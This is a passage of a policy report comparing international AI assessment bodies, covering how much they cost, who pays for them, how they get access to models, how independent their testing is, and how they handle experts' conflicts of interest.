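### Who gets to run the models

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists what each institute did in all three exercises, based on their published records. The institutes that led the exercises also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran some tests of their own. Canada and Kenya have no recorded runs in any exercise.

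Kenya's role nonetheless grew from checking answers in Kiswahili to writing ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise. Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the network has no Indian member to check their scoring in the first two.

Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part in a test doesn't give an institute the ability to conduct one. They want every participant to get direct access to models and to lead part of the work. They caution that a report can leave out some of what an institute did, and that Canada or Kenya may have preferred the language work. Canada's position also makes it hard to blame national poverty alone.

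The recommendation would impose little burden where the models are already public. Singapore put the datasets for the second exercise into an open-source toolkit, so Kenya could in principle repeat that exercise without asking anyone. It would still need computing power and engineers, which may be the greater obstacle for Kenya.

### What governments gain by keeping it loose

The network began testing within six months of Raimondo's announcement, which a body with a treaty to ratify could hardly have done. Governments did not have to agree on a site, a director or a common budget, and the engineers who did the testing could fix each other's code. The network's members can also run tests when published evidence is missing, unlike the UN Panel or the Safety Report.

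The network can also keep working when a member loses interest. The United States chaired it at first, played only a small part in the second exercise and took no part in the third. It remains a member, and the network still uses its technical work. The hacking tests in the third exercise used software from the American centre, and the 2026 guidance builds on a document from NIST, the US standards agency. A body that depended on American money or an American headquarters might have fared worse.

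But a government can change an institute's purpose as easily as its name. Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, asked in the week after the launch whether the American institute would last. The network's aims have narrowed since then. Its accounts of its work in 2026 don't mention synthetic content, which was one of three main subjects at the first meeting. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, had urged the network to seek agreement on companies' safety frameworks, the policies in which developers say how they will handle severe risks. The network's guidance so far covers how to measure a model, but not what a developer should do about the result.

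The institutes respond that measurement comes first. Adam Beaumont, then interim director of AISI, said that the network would help partners develop "rigorous, practical ways of testing advanced AI". The first exercise gives this view some support, because it showed that institutes could get results several points apart on school mathematics. The Trump administration and European governments can also still cooperate on measurement.

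Beaumont also said that evaluation has to be as global as the AI systems, but the network's membership is not yet that global. It has had the same ten members since 2024, and Kenya is the only one from Africa. China attended the Bletchley summit, as Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* noted, but has never joined the network. Its absence probably makes it easier for the members to share code and discuss hacking tests. It also means that China hasn't endorsed the network's methods, although many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

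### Access that companies can withdraw

Nearly all the models tested in the joint exercises had open weights, so the institutes could download them without a developer's help. The exception was a closed model used as one of the two agents in Singapore's part of the third exercise. One of the two automated judges in that part was also a closed model. Relying on open models was practical for ten institutes with different powers and budgets, but the models that worry governments most are often the newest ones, whose weights only their developers hold.

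Most members can test a company's models only if the company agrees. The American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and that autumn it worked with the British institute to test an Anthropic model before release. Hersey saw signs that the UK was moving away from a law that would require companies to give access. Of the ten members, the EU has the clearest power to require it, under its AI Act.

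A company that grants access voluntarily can decide which version of a model an institute sees, for how long, and whether the institute's staff can examine the model's inner workings or only its answers. It can also refuse access to the next model, so an institute that wants to test that model has a reason to be tactful about the current one, even if nobody asks it to be. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because the results most likely to cause trouble are often confidential.

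Governments reply that their institutes are technical bodies, not regulators, and that companies share more, and earlier, when they don't fear a penalty. The joint test of Anthropic's model partly supports this argument, since it took place before the model's public release and no law required it. But it doesn't show what would have happened if the institutes had asked to delay the release.

Voluntary cooperation has continued to spread. In November 2026, Canada, other governments and developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere signed a declaration in Paris (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). The declaration acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone (Dutch government, 2026, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*). Some companies have also promised to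 give private evaluators access. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a fair warning about such promises, since an evaluator can spend weeks inside a company and still not see what it needs.

### Staff who come from the companies they test

The institutes need people who have trained or tested very large models, and most of those people have worked for a developer. Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024, had led research at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind. People also move from the institutes to developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025.

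Former employees of a developer know where its own tests are weak, and an institute without them would have to rely much more on the developer's word. But they may also judge their old colleagues leniently or be influenced by their hopes for their next job. The EU panel's ban on current ties to AI providers would not prevent either problem.

The network advises evaluators to publish their methods so that others can repeat the work, which is its best protection against lenient testing. If three institutes with different staff test the same open model, comparing their scores has a good chance of revealing that one was lenient. With an unreleased model, the developer chooses which institutes may examine it, and there may be only one.

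## What the bodies cost, who pays and whether they duplicate one another

The governments in the network of AI institutes already pay their own engineers, so they can run joint tests without a common budget. The other bodies also use people and premises that somebody else pays for, so their accounts show only part of what they cost, and that part differs from body to body.

| Body | Money | Staff | Who pays | Unpaid work |
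|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | CHF 6.9 million spent in 2025 | Geneva secretariat, plus support units in several countries | Governments, voluntarily; two UN agencies pay the top two salaries | Hundreds of hours from each author |
| Global Partnership on AI | About C$1.7 million a year from Ottawa for the Montreal centre until 2025; €20,000 a year from each country that joins now | OECD secretariat, plus separate staff at three centres | Member governments, and the centres' own backers | About 150 experts in 2024 |
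| Safety Report | About £783,000 in contracts for the 2026 edition, without civil servants' pay | Nine in the British institute, five at Mila | British government | Outside reviewers, and probably much of the writers' time |
| UN Panel | Unpublished | 21 people from several UN bodies | UN bodies and four donors; the donors' amounts are unpublished | All 40 members |
| EU scientific panel | Fees for requested tasks, plus travel | Commission officials | European Commission | Alerts that members start themselves |
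| Network of AI institutes | No common budget | Each institute's own; more than 100 technical staff in the UK | Each member government | Little, since salaried staff run the tests |

These figures are a poor basis for ranking the bodies because they cover different expenses. Part of the gap between the Safety Report and the IPCC arises because the Safety Report's total leaves out the cost of nine civil servants, while the IPCC's includes travel to its meetings for people from poorer countries.

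### "Within existing resources"

The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the UN Panel "within existing resources". In UN budgeting, this means governments vote no new money, so any office that lends staff has to take them off other work.

In February 2026, a journalist pointed out that the UN expected to run out of money by July, the month of the Panel's first report, and asked how it would pay for the Panel. In *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres replied that there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding", but he did not name an amount or a donor. He also expected governments to pay their dues and to change the UN's financial rules. When another journalist asked why he thought the United States would pay, he answered that dues were an obligation, not a matter of confidence.

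A draft resolution that the UN (2025) circulated in July already encouraged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to support the Panel and the Global Dialogue, for example by paying for people from developing countries to travel. Contributions were to be made public "in the interest of full transparency". In *Call for a Global Fund on artificial intelligence*, Guterres (2026) urged governments, industry and civil society to contribute to the Panel's work, which could mean giving evidence as well as money.

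Tucker and colleagues point out that the Panel has named its four donors but not what they gave. The list therefore doesn't show whether a donor paid for a few plane tickets or made a large grant. The Assembly voted the Panel no money, which avoided an argument about the budget but let donors decide how much the Panel could do beyond what borrowed staff could manage.

### Two UN panels with itemised costs

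Governments have had much better information about the cost of other UN science panels. In November 2024 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted by 144 to 3, with 30 abstentions, to create a panel of 21 scientists on the effects of nuclear war. They too would serve in a personal capacity after an open call. The UN's *Programme budget implications of draft resolution A/C.1/79/L.39* (2024) gives the extra costs in US dollars:

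| Item | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video links for 20 meetings a year | 46,000 | 46,000 | – |
| Webcasting | 5,900 | 5,900 | – |
| Travel for the chair | 9,500 | 9,500 | – |
| Documents in six languages | – | 43,200 | 115,100 |
| Staff assessment, an internal levy on UN salaries | – | 5,200 | 13,800 |
| Total | 61,400 | 109,800 | 128,900 |

The estimated cost for the three years is $300,100, and documents are the largest item. The UN expected to spend about $2.88 a word on issuing them in its six official languages, so a 20,000-word report would cost about $58,000. The estimate doesn't cover the scientists' time, travel by anyone except the chair, or new studies, which the panel may commission.

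UN officials wrote that they could find nothing to cut or postpone in the relevant parts of the 2025 budget to free $61,400, and they asked for new money. This makes the instruction on AI hard to take literally, because the 21 people who support the UN Panel must cost far more than that. The ITU and UNESCO have their own budgets, which probably made it easier to lend staff, but those staff would otherwise have been doing other work.

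The preparations for a UN panel on chemicals and waste were much more expensive. A working group of governments had to negotiate the panel's rules before it could be set up. UNEP's *Contributions and pledges, 2024 budget and expenditures and proposed 2025 budget* (2024) lists spending of $0.8 million in 2022, $3.3 million in 2023 and about $2.5 million in 2024, with another $2.4 million planned for the first three months of 2025. The preparations alone come to about $9 million, thirty times the nuclear-war panel's three-year total.

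Meetings between governments account for much of the difference. Eight days of final negotiations, including support for 160 participants, made up two-thirds of the 2025 budget. Staff, consultants and their travel made up about a fifth.

Donors had given or promised $7.6 million by the end of October 2024. Switzerland provided more than a third of it and Norway almost a fifth, while the United States gave $128,713. UNEP lent the process $228,000 and later turned the loan into a grant. With five months to go, the organisers were $1.4 million short. These figures exclude in-kind help from UNEP, China, France and Switzerland.

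Based on these figures, the plenary that the G77 wanted for the UN Panel would have cost roughly $3.2 million a year, assuming two meetings at the cost of the chemicals negotiations. It might have cost much less in New York, where nearly every government already has diplomats. But it would still have needed interpreters, documents and officials to run it, and the Panel's present arrangements barely cover the scientists.

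### What forty unpaid experts are worth

Suppose that each member of the UN Panel spends a fifth of their working time on it, or one day a week, and earns $150,000 a year. Both numbers are illustrative. The calculation is:

- 40 members × 0.2 = 8 full-time posts
- 8 posts × $150,000 = $1.2 million a year

That figure is four times what the UN budgeted for the nuclear-war panel over three years, and it excludes pensions, insurance and office space. Borrowed staff add to the hidden cost. If the 21 people in the secretariat spent half their time on the Panel at the same salary, their work would be worth nearly $1.6 million a year.

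Universities pay for most of the members' time, because most of the people the United Nations lists are professors. The money ultimately comes from taxpayers, students and research funders, few of whom agreed to support a UN body. A large American university can probably find someone to take over a member's course more easily than Makerere University in Uganda can. Members presumably also do some of the work in the evenings and at weekends, which takes up their own and their families' time.

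Companies pay for their own employees' time, and high salaries make their share of the cost larger than their share of the seats. If the four researchers from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce earned $600,000 each, their day a week would be worth $480,000 a year. The other 36 members' time would be worth $1.08 million at the original salary. A tenth of the members would then contribute almost a third of the value of the donated time, though this gives them no extra votes.

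### Whether to borrow an institution or build one

Supporters of using existing institutions expect lower costs, staff who can start at once, and faster results. The Safety Report is evidence for their claim about speed, since it was first published six months after it was commissioned. The UN Panel's first report came 21 months after governments agreed to create a panel. The panel's members worked on it for only the last four months, so most of the delay came from negotiating the panel's terms and choosing its members.

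A slower schedule can also improve the quality of reports. Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares the Panel's yearly reports with cycles of six to seven years at the IPCC and three years at IPBES, the IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity. Those longer cycles leave time for extensive review of drafts.

An international body can save money by sharing an existing institute's office, payroll and legal identity. Donated staff time also saves the body money, but it costs the lender just as much, so the total cost does not fall. Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in which national governments collect and analyse most of the data on AI risks and the UN compiles their reports. The World Health Organization monitors epidemics this way, and the UN's agencies for aviation and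 atomic energy also rely on countries or their regulators to assess themselves.

This would cost the UN little, but it would work badly for governments with no AI institute to do the measuring. Governments with large AI industries would also be reporting on companies they want to succeed. A worrying test result from an unreleased model is easier to conceal than an epidemic, which is hard to hide from neighbouring countries for long, because few people may know of it.

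The case for a new body rests on a mandate from all states, stable funding and wider membership. Rebecca Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that several large technology companies founded. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) contrasts the Panel, which all 193 UN members established, with a G7 meeting where leaders and technology executives met while the rest of the world looked on. The Panel's mandate is valuable to countries that have never had a seat at such a meeting, but only 117 governments voted to appoint the Panel's members, which weakens the mandate a little.

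Stable funding is the least convincing part of the case. The IPCC has existed since 1988 and still depends on voluntary contributions, and the UN Panel started with no budget. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*, from the American think tank AEI, argues that all UN work depends on money from member states, especially the United States, which was reviewing its support for every international organisation. An established body with compulsory dues would be safer. The Global Partnership moved closer to that arrangement when it merged with the OECD.

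A new body could also try to work without governments. The International Panel on Social Progress (IPSP), an academic group that doesn't work on AI, seeks money from universities, foundations, international organisations and philanthropists so that no single funder can interfere. IPSP's *Partnership and funding* sets out a budget that grows from €1.5 million to €2.5 million between 2024 and 2027. That would be affordable for an AI panel, but its staff would spend much of their time raising money, and no government would have promised to read its reports.

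### The UN Panel and the Safety Report

The Safety Report and the Panel both review existing research on the risks of AI and aim to report about once a year. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel. The United Nations denies any duplication, arguing that the Panel provides continuing assessments, "unlike one-off reports or time-limited initiatives". The Safety Report is renewed year by year, so "time-limited" describes it more fairly than "one-off".

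The UN has a better argument about membership, since the Panel presents its work to every UN member, while only 29 countries have a nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel.

In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Pouget and colleagues hoped to avoid such overlap by pairing a broad UN assessment involving governments with a separately hosted yearly report by independent scientists. The two groups could share some advisers, but linking them too closely might slow the scientists down. The paper also allowed for the British-led process to continue until its replacement was ready.

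Governments adopted only half of the Carnegie paper's plan. They left the Safety Report outside the UN, but made the UN Panel scientist-led and annual, without the plenary that might have committed them to its findings. As a result, the UN Panel produces a second report of the kind the paper wanted from independent scientists, instead of the kind it wanted from the UN.

The Safety Report narrowed its scope in 2026, which reduced the overlap, but the Panel then devoted its first thematic brief to loss of control, a central subject of the Safety Report. The brief added coverage of incidents from the summer of 2026, which came too late for the Safety Report's February edition. Thematic briefs let the Panel publish faster, but Oweke notes that they receive less scientific scrutiny than its yearly reports.

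The duplication costs little money. Closing the Safety Report would save the British government less than £1 million a year in contracts, plus a small secretariat's pay. Experts' time is scarcer than money. Bengio also sits on the EU's scientific panel, and a specialist who reviews a chapter on cyberattacks for one body has less time to review one for another.

A second assessment can be worth its cost as an independent check, as when three government institutes tested the same model and found errors in their software. The UN Panel and the Safety Report are too closely connected to check each other in that way. The better reason to keep both is that one could continue if the other lost its funding or was changed. Britain could stop paying for the Safety Report, and the General Assembly could change the Panel when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in 2027. At a session on the Safety Report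 in February 2026, Bengio pledged continued support for such reporting, according to a summary in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026).

The Panel could reduce the waste without any new agreement. It could rely on the Safety Report for most of the technical evidence on advanced systems and have its own members work on subjects that the report has dropped, such as the environment. The Panel would then have to disclose that it was relying on a report its own co-chair had led.

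### Whether a conference could do the job

Bommasani argued for NeurIPS before the UN Panel took shape, when he thought no existing body was working to build scientific consensus on AI policy. He didn't want to give the job to the Safety Report because more than a hundred people already spent many months summarising the evidence for it. He ruled out the international AI summits as too political. At the 2023 summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of addressing the full range of AI risks. Her successor, JD Vance, told the 2025 summit that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety.

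Bommasani suggests starting with three trials:

- a standing group that works through the year and presents its conclusions at the conference;
- a special track for papers that compare conflicting evidence or survey what scientists think;
- a public debate on a disputed question, with surveys of researchers before and after it.

The surveys look the most useful. The UN Panel can report "broad consensus" among its forty members, but a survey of thousands of researchers would show how many accept a finding and whether hearing the arguments changes their minds. Natural language processing researchers ran a similar survey of their field in 2022.

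He also names two questions on which agreement would help governments: which tests of AI models are trustworthy, and how a law should decide which models it covers. For the second, some researchers support thresholds based on the computing power used in training, some consider them a poor guide to risk, and some would combine them with other measures.

Between them, the network of institutes and the EU panel now work on both questions. By Bommasani's argument, this overlap matters more than the overlap between two summaries of the evidence, because he thinks duplicated work is generally harmless but rival attempts to form a consensus can split a field.

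He expects many researchers to object that policy is none of the conference's business, and he replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI policy and has always widened its scope. He expects others to say that AI researchers disagree too much. He answers that climate scientists also disagreed strongly, and that people with opposite expectations of AI can still agree on better ways to measure it. This reply works better for tests than for legal thresholds, because a threshold decides which companies face regulation and the conference depends on the AI industry for much of its money.

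Bommasani calls the trials low-cost but gives no figure. They would mostly use researchers' unpaid time, at a conference that had to handle more than 25,000 submissions in 2025. Governments would also be free to ignore the results. A yearly survey still seems worth trying, because the UN Panel and the Safety Report could both cite it, and neither has a comparable way to find out what researchers across the field think.

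### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has started the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has its own treaty and will have its headquarters in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Eight more countries, including Iran, Tanzania and Vietnam, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Yicai's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026).

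The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation is not yet fully running. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) reports that it had 38 founding members by 9 November and that China had just become the first to ratify the agreement. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China would keep working to bring it into operation, focusing on practical cooperation and training for Global South countries.

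These aims make it a coordination body, so it overlaps more with the Global Partnership and the UN's Global Dialogue than with the UN Panel. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), called the organisation a "natural development" of a governance initiative that China had proposed in 2023. He evidently didn't treat it as a rival. None of the founding members named in these reports belongs to the network of AI institutes. The organisation could therefore help countries that the network has left out, but it could also lead to two groups of governments that test and discuss AI separately.

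### The cost of a joint laboratory

All these sums are small beside the cost of a laboratory that builds advanced AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several proposals for one. One plan would let only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory develop models that need more than 10^23 operations to train, and another would give a Multinational AGI Consortium the same monopoly above 10^24. Both limits are well below the 10^25 at which the EU presumes a systemic risk, so either laboratory would have to take over much of the work that the leading companies now do, and buy the chips, electricity, security and staff to do it. Even Britain's taskforce for testing other people's models started with £100 million. CERN costs its members more than CHF 1 billion a year, over a hundred times what the IPCC spends. Academics on loan and spare offices would cover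 very little of the cost of such a laboratory, so governments would need to commit to many years of fixed contributions before work could start.

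## How the bodies guard against capture and conflicts of interest

The bodies differ widely in how they handle the outside interests that borrowed experts bring with them:

| Body | Who selects the experts | May company employees serve? | Are declarations public? | Who reviews them | Who approves the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | The bureau, mainly from nominations | Case by case | No | The bureau, then a standing committee | Governments, line by line for the summary |
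| Global Partnership (2022 rules) | Governments, through the Executive Council | Unclear | Unclear | Secretariat and support centres | The experts who led the project |
| Safety Report | Bengio picks the writers; governments nominate the advisory panel | As advisers and reviewers; unclear for writers | Unclear | Unclear | Bengio |
| UN Panel | The Secretary-General proposes, the General Assembly appoints | Yes | No | Nobody named | The 40 members |
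| EU scientific panel | European Commission | Not if they work for an AI provider | Yes | Secretariat | The members, by majority for an alert |
| Network of AI institutes | Each institute hires its own staff | Former employees do; unclear for current ones | Unclear | Unclear | The institutes that took part |

The UN and EU took nearly opposite approaches to guarding their panels against capture. The UN gave governments no say over its panel's text but let company employees help write it. The EU barred company employees from its panel but left its own officials in charge of almost everything else.

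The bodies also differ on what members must declare. The European Union (2025) asks for any interest that others might reasonably see as compromising. The UN's draft resolution of 4 June 2025 had a similar test, encouraging candidates to disclose "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. The next draft made disclosure compulsory but dropped those words, and the adopted resolution requires candidates to disclose "all conflicts of interest". A candidate could therefore leave out a tie they consider harmless, even if others might see it as a conflict.

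### How far AI researchers depend on industry

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), the best-known study of academics' ties to technology companies, examined the careers of computer science professors at Berkeley, MIT, Stanford and Toronto. Of the 149 professors whose funding it could establish, 77 had received a grant or award from one of fourteen large technology companies. When the study added student funding and past jobs, including internships, 125 of 148 had some financial tie, as did 32 of the 33 who had published on the ethics of AI.

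Those percentages leave out about 120 professors whose websites gave too little information. If none of them had a tie, the overall share would fall from 84 to 47 per cent. The study also counted an old internship the same as a current grant, and it covered only elite universities.

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, counted only the company funding acknowledged in each paper. They examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share with company funding rose from less than 2 per cent around 2015 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022, when the data end. Public and non-profit funders supported about half of the papers from 2018 to 2022.

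The two studies are compatible, because a professor may have taken a company fellowship at 25 and funded every later paper with public money. But the lower figure understates companies' role, since a company that pays an author's salary may not appear in the acknowledgements. The database also did not cover NeurIPS, the conference that Bommasani wants to lead scientific consensus on AI policy.

Company-funded papers were also more likely to be highly cited. About 12 per cent of them were, compared with 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of papers with no funding. An assessment that starts from the most cited work will therefore give more weight to company-funded research than one that samples the whole field.

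The newest detailed evidence on conflicts of interest comes from research on social media, which depends on some of the same companies as AI research. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) studied 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals and traced 1,210 authors' ties to Google, Meta, Microsoft and X. In 49 per cent of the papers, at least one author had a tie recent enough to fall under the journal's disclosure rules, but only 20 per cent of the papers mentioned such a tie anywhere in the text.

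Only 21 per cent of the authors had such a tie, but those with three or more papers in these journals were likely to have one, and almost all of those with six or more did. Independent researchers are therefore not rare, but prominent ones are. If AI research is similar, a body that seeks the field's most distinguished people will tend to pick those closest to industry.

Even a professor who takes no company money may hesitate to offend the firms that hire most of their students. Industry took about 63 per cent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada in 2024, down from 77 per cent in 2022, according to Wally Boston's *AI in Academia*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the number of new AI PhDs in the two countries grew by 22 per cent over the same period, and that all the growth went to academia.

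Academic researchers also depend on companies for computing power. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs, the chips that train AI models, at a time. About 85 per cent had no budget for renting more through the cloud. Public grants have also become harder to get. The US National Science Foundation funded 19 per cent of proposals in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 26 per cent. A public pilot scheme has given about 900 research teams and educators access to AI resources, but a company can still offer a laboratory far more.

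### Excluding people with ties

Public health has long experience of limiting industry influence. Abdalla and Abdalla describe how American tobacco companies set up a research council in the 1950s, with distinguished scientists as advisers. By 1986 it had provided more than $130 million in support for research that produced nearly 2,600 papers. Much of the research was good, but most of the money went to subjects other than the health effects of smoking, because the people in charge, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous. The companies could therefore influence what scientists studied without asking any of them to falsify a result.

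Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that the comparison with AI has limits, because technology companies make many useful products and researchers often need access to those products to criticise them. They argue that the companies' money shifts research, though they don't claim that the companies set out to corrupt academics. They think universities should curtail these financial relationships instead of merely disclosing them.

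A ban on anyone who had ever had a tie would be unworkable. At the four universities, only 23 of the 148 professors with known records would have been eligible, including just one of the 33 who had written on AI ethics. A ban on current employees, like the EU's, presumably excludes far fewer people but leaves most of the ties in place. ICCL objected to the EU's plan for that reason.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite research from many fields in which industry-linked studies lean towards the results the industry prefers. This is good evidence that money affects research, but weaker evidence that it affects committees, where a member with industry ties has to persuade colleagues who may have none.

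### Publishing declarations

Declarations are useful only if they are complete. In the social media study, 227 papers included a declaration of no competing interests, yet 42 per cent of those papers had a tie that the journals' rules covered.

Some failures to disclose conflicts of interest are probably due to confusion. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) reports that most scientists know they should declare payments and shares, but disagree about whether to declare past funding, special access to data and joint work. It suggests that journals should prompt authors several times and penalise those who fail to disclose, if necessary by retracting the paper. An international panel could easily do the prompting by asking about each kind of tie separately.

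Outsiders can't reliably fill gaps in members' disclosures. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared editors' CVs with public records and found that the records showed only 14 per cent of the years of company funding. A journalist who searches for a panel member's grants will therefore miss most of them unless the member discloses them.

A published conflict-of-interest form can also contain almost no useful information. In UNFCCC's *SBM014 Conflict of interest declaration*, the record of one meeting of a UN climate body, members declare in identical words that they have no conflict with anything on the agenda, without saying who employs or funds them.

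*AI Security Priorities* (2026), written under the rules of the American research organisation RAND, contains a much better example of a conflict-of-interest disclosure. The disclosure names three authors who work for Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI developers, and lists the recommendations that could expand the market for Irregular's services. A UN Panel member who works for Meta could easily write a similar disclosure about open-weight models.

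Tucker and colleagues compare three ways of handling experts' declarations of interest. The European Medicines Agency publishes them in a searchable database, the World Health Organization (WHO) discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps its forms confidential but has a committee review them. They recommend a searchable public database for the UN Panel. This suits AI because many of the people who might review a form in private have ties similar to those they would be reviewing.

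But disclosure can backfire. An adviser who has declared an interest may feel free to argue harder for it, and listeners may take the admission as a sign of honesty and not discount the advice enough. Even after a member discloses an interest, someone still has to decide what that member may work on.

### Recusal and balanced teams

Journals expect editors to step aside when a recent co-author submits a paper. In the social media study, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that editors with company ties handled papers by recent co-authors in 11 per cent of their cases, and found no such cases among editors without company ties. About a third of the papers with academic editors had an editor with a recent company tie, and none of the published papers mentioned it. Evidently, someone other than the person concerned needs to apply a recusal rule.

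Recusal works best for a narrow task. If the EU panel considers an alert about one company's model, a member with a grant from that company can leave the discussion to the other 59. Recusal works badly for a general assessment. An employee of Google DeepMind has an interest in chapters on AI's abilities, jobs, market concentration and regulation, so a strict rule would leave them with little to do. A chapter's working group of five or six people might also lose its only specialist.

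UNEP, the UN's environment programme, circulated a draft conflict-of-interest policy during the negotiations over the UN panel on chemicals and waste. Its definition of a conflict closely resembles the IPCC's, but it also takes into account whether a person acts alone or in a team and how much influence they have over the text. An AI body could adjust the rule in the same way, for example by letting someone with company ties comment on a chapter but not lead it.

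The usual remedy for bias is to balance a panel's membership, which works better for opinions than for financial interests. If one member earns a salary from Google, the panel would struggle to find another with an opposing financial interest.

Including different kinds of members also doesn't guarantee that they all have influence. The Partnership on AI brought universities and civil society groups together with the technology companies that founded it. Abdalla and Abdalla quote a complaint that no non-profit member had "any power in this partnership". The human rights group Access Now left because it had seen no sign that the partnership changed companies' attitudes.

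Governments may not agree on what makes a committee balanced. In talks at the WHO, European countries made proposals that could have let industry representatives join an expert committee drafting text for the negotiators. According to Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of the idea, many developing countries feared that experts described as independent would serve richer countries and push aside developing countries' proposals. Adding a few company scientists would not have made the committee look more balanced to them.

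### One professor under each body's rules

Suppose Professor Marchetti teaches at a public university. Halden, the imaginary AI company from the EU example, has given her university $400,000 for her research. She also spends one paid day a week at Halden's laboratory. Each body would treat her differently:

- **EU scientific panel:** She can't join while she works for Halden. If she resigns, she can probably keep the grant, but she must declare both, and the secretariat can keep her away from tasks that concern Halden.
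- **UN Panel:** She can join and keep both. The United Nations already lists a member with two such posts, Silvio Savarese of Salesforce and Stanford. She must disclose the job, but whether she mentions the grant may depend on whether she considers it a conflict. No published rule prevents her from drafting a passage about Halden's models.
- **IPCC rules, applied to AI:** The bureau reads her confidential form and may ask her to give up the job or step back from some topics. If that doesn't resolve the conflict, she normally has to leave, unless her contribution is unique.
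- **Global Partnership, 2022 rules:** She has to declare that she has no conflicts. On a project about electricity data she might do so honestly. On one about Halden's products she could not.
- **Safety Report:** Bengio chooses the writers, so the decision is his.
- **Network of AI institutes:** The answer presumably depends on the staff rules of the country that wants to hire her.

Two other sets of rules show how far opinions differ. The InterAcademy Partnership gives nominating academies a checklist. The first two questions are whether the nominee or an organisation she works for could profit from the panel's conclusions, and Marchetti would have to answer yes to both. That wouldn't exclude her, because the policy rejects fixed standards and accepts that a conflict in one setting may be "even desirable" in another for the expertise that comes with it. The academy that nominates her is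 supposed to make the judgement, and she may well be a member of it.

The Oxford plan for the UN, by Morse and colleagues, would bar people who work in industry from the committee that writes the report. It doesn't mention research grants, and it allows former employees, so someone could resign from a company and apply the next day. People who still work in industry could take one of the three places in each working group for experts with industry ties.

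Most of these rules are strict about employment but barely address grants, although a grant may create the more serious conflict. Marchetti could replace a day's pay fairly easily, but the $400,000 grant may support several doctoral students who would have to leave without it. In the social media study, joint work was the most common tie, followed by funding. Employment, which the rules restrict most, was the least common.

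### Whether insiders should write the findings

The main disagreement is over whether a body can understand the newest AI systems without members who build them. Companies do withhold a lot of information. They produce almost all notable models, and developers released 80 of the 95 from 2025 without their training code, according to Stanford HAI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training data of several of their largest systems. A professor with four GPUs can't build a comparable model to study.

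Some experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) doubted the rigour and neutrality of companies' research, but the study also emphasises that companies have unmatched access to talented researchers and to data on how people use AI.

Morse and colleagues accept that people in industry have unparalleled information, and would take evidence from them. The industry council in their plan could comment on a working draft but not rewrite it. It could add a footnote if all its members agreed, though rival companies seldom would. Readers would see from the footnote that the objection came from industry, whereas a company employee on the writing team might get a sentence softened without readers knowing.

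It seems better to consult AI company employees than to make them members. They can share practical experience, such as knowing how a training run goes wrong, in an interview or in comments on a draft, and membership wouldn't free them to share confidential test results. Membership would give them a say in which questions the body studies and which findings come first, and outside reviewers find it hard to make up for a question the body left out.

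Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that company ties were unusually common in research on people who share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms. They can't show that company money caused the difference, but a company would have good reason to prefer that researchers study its users instead of its product.

A committee with no experience of large models may ask witnesses the wrong questions or miss an evasive answer. Admitting former employees of AI companies can help, but some will still own shares in their old company. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) would bar anyone who directly owns shares in a company, or whose immediate family does, from evaluating it. A panel could apply the same rule to whoever drafts a chapter on that company's models.

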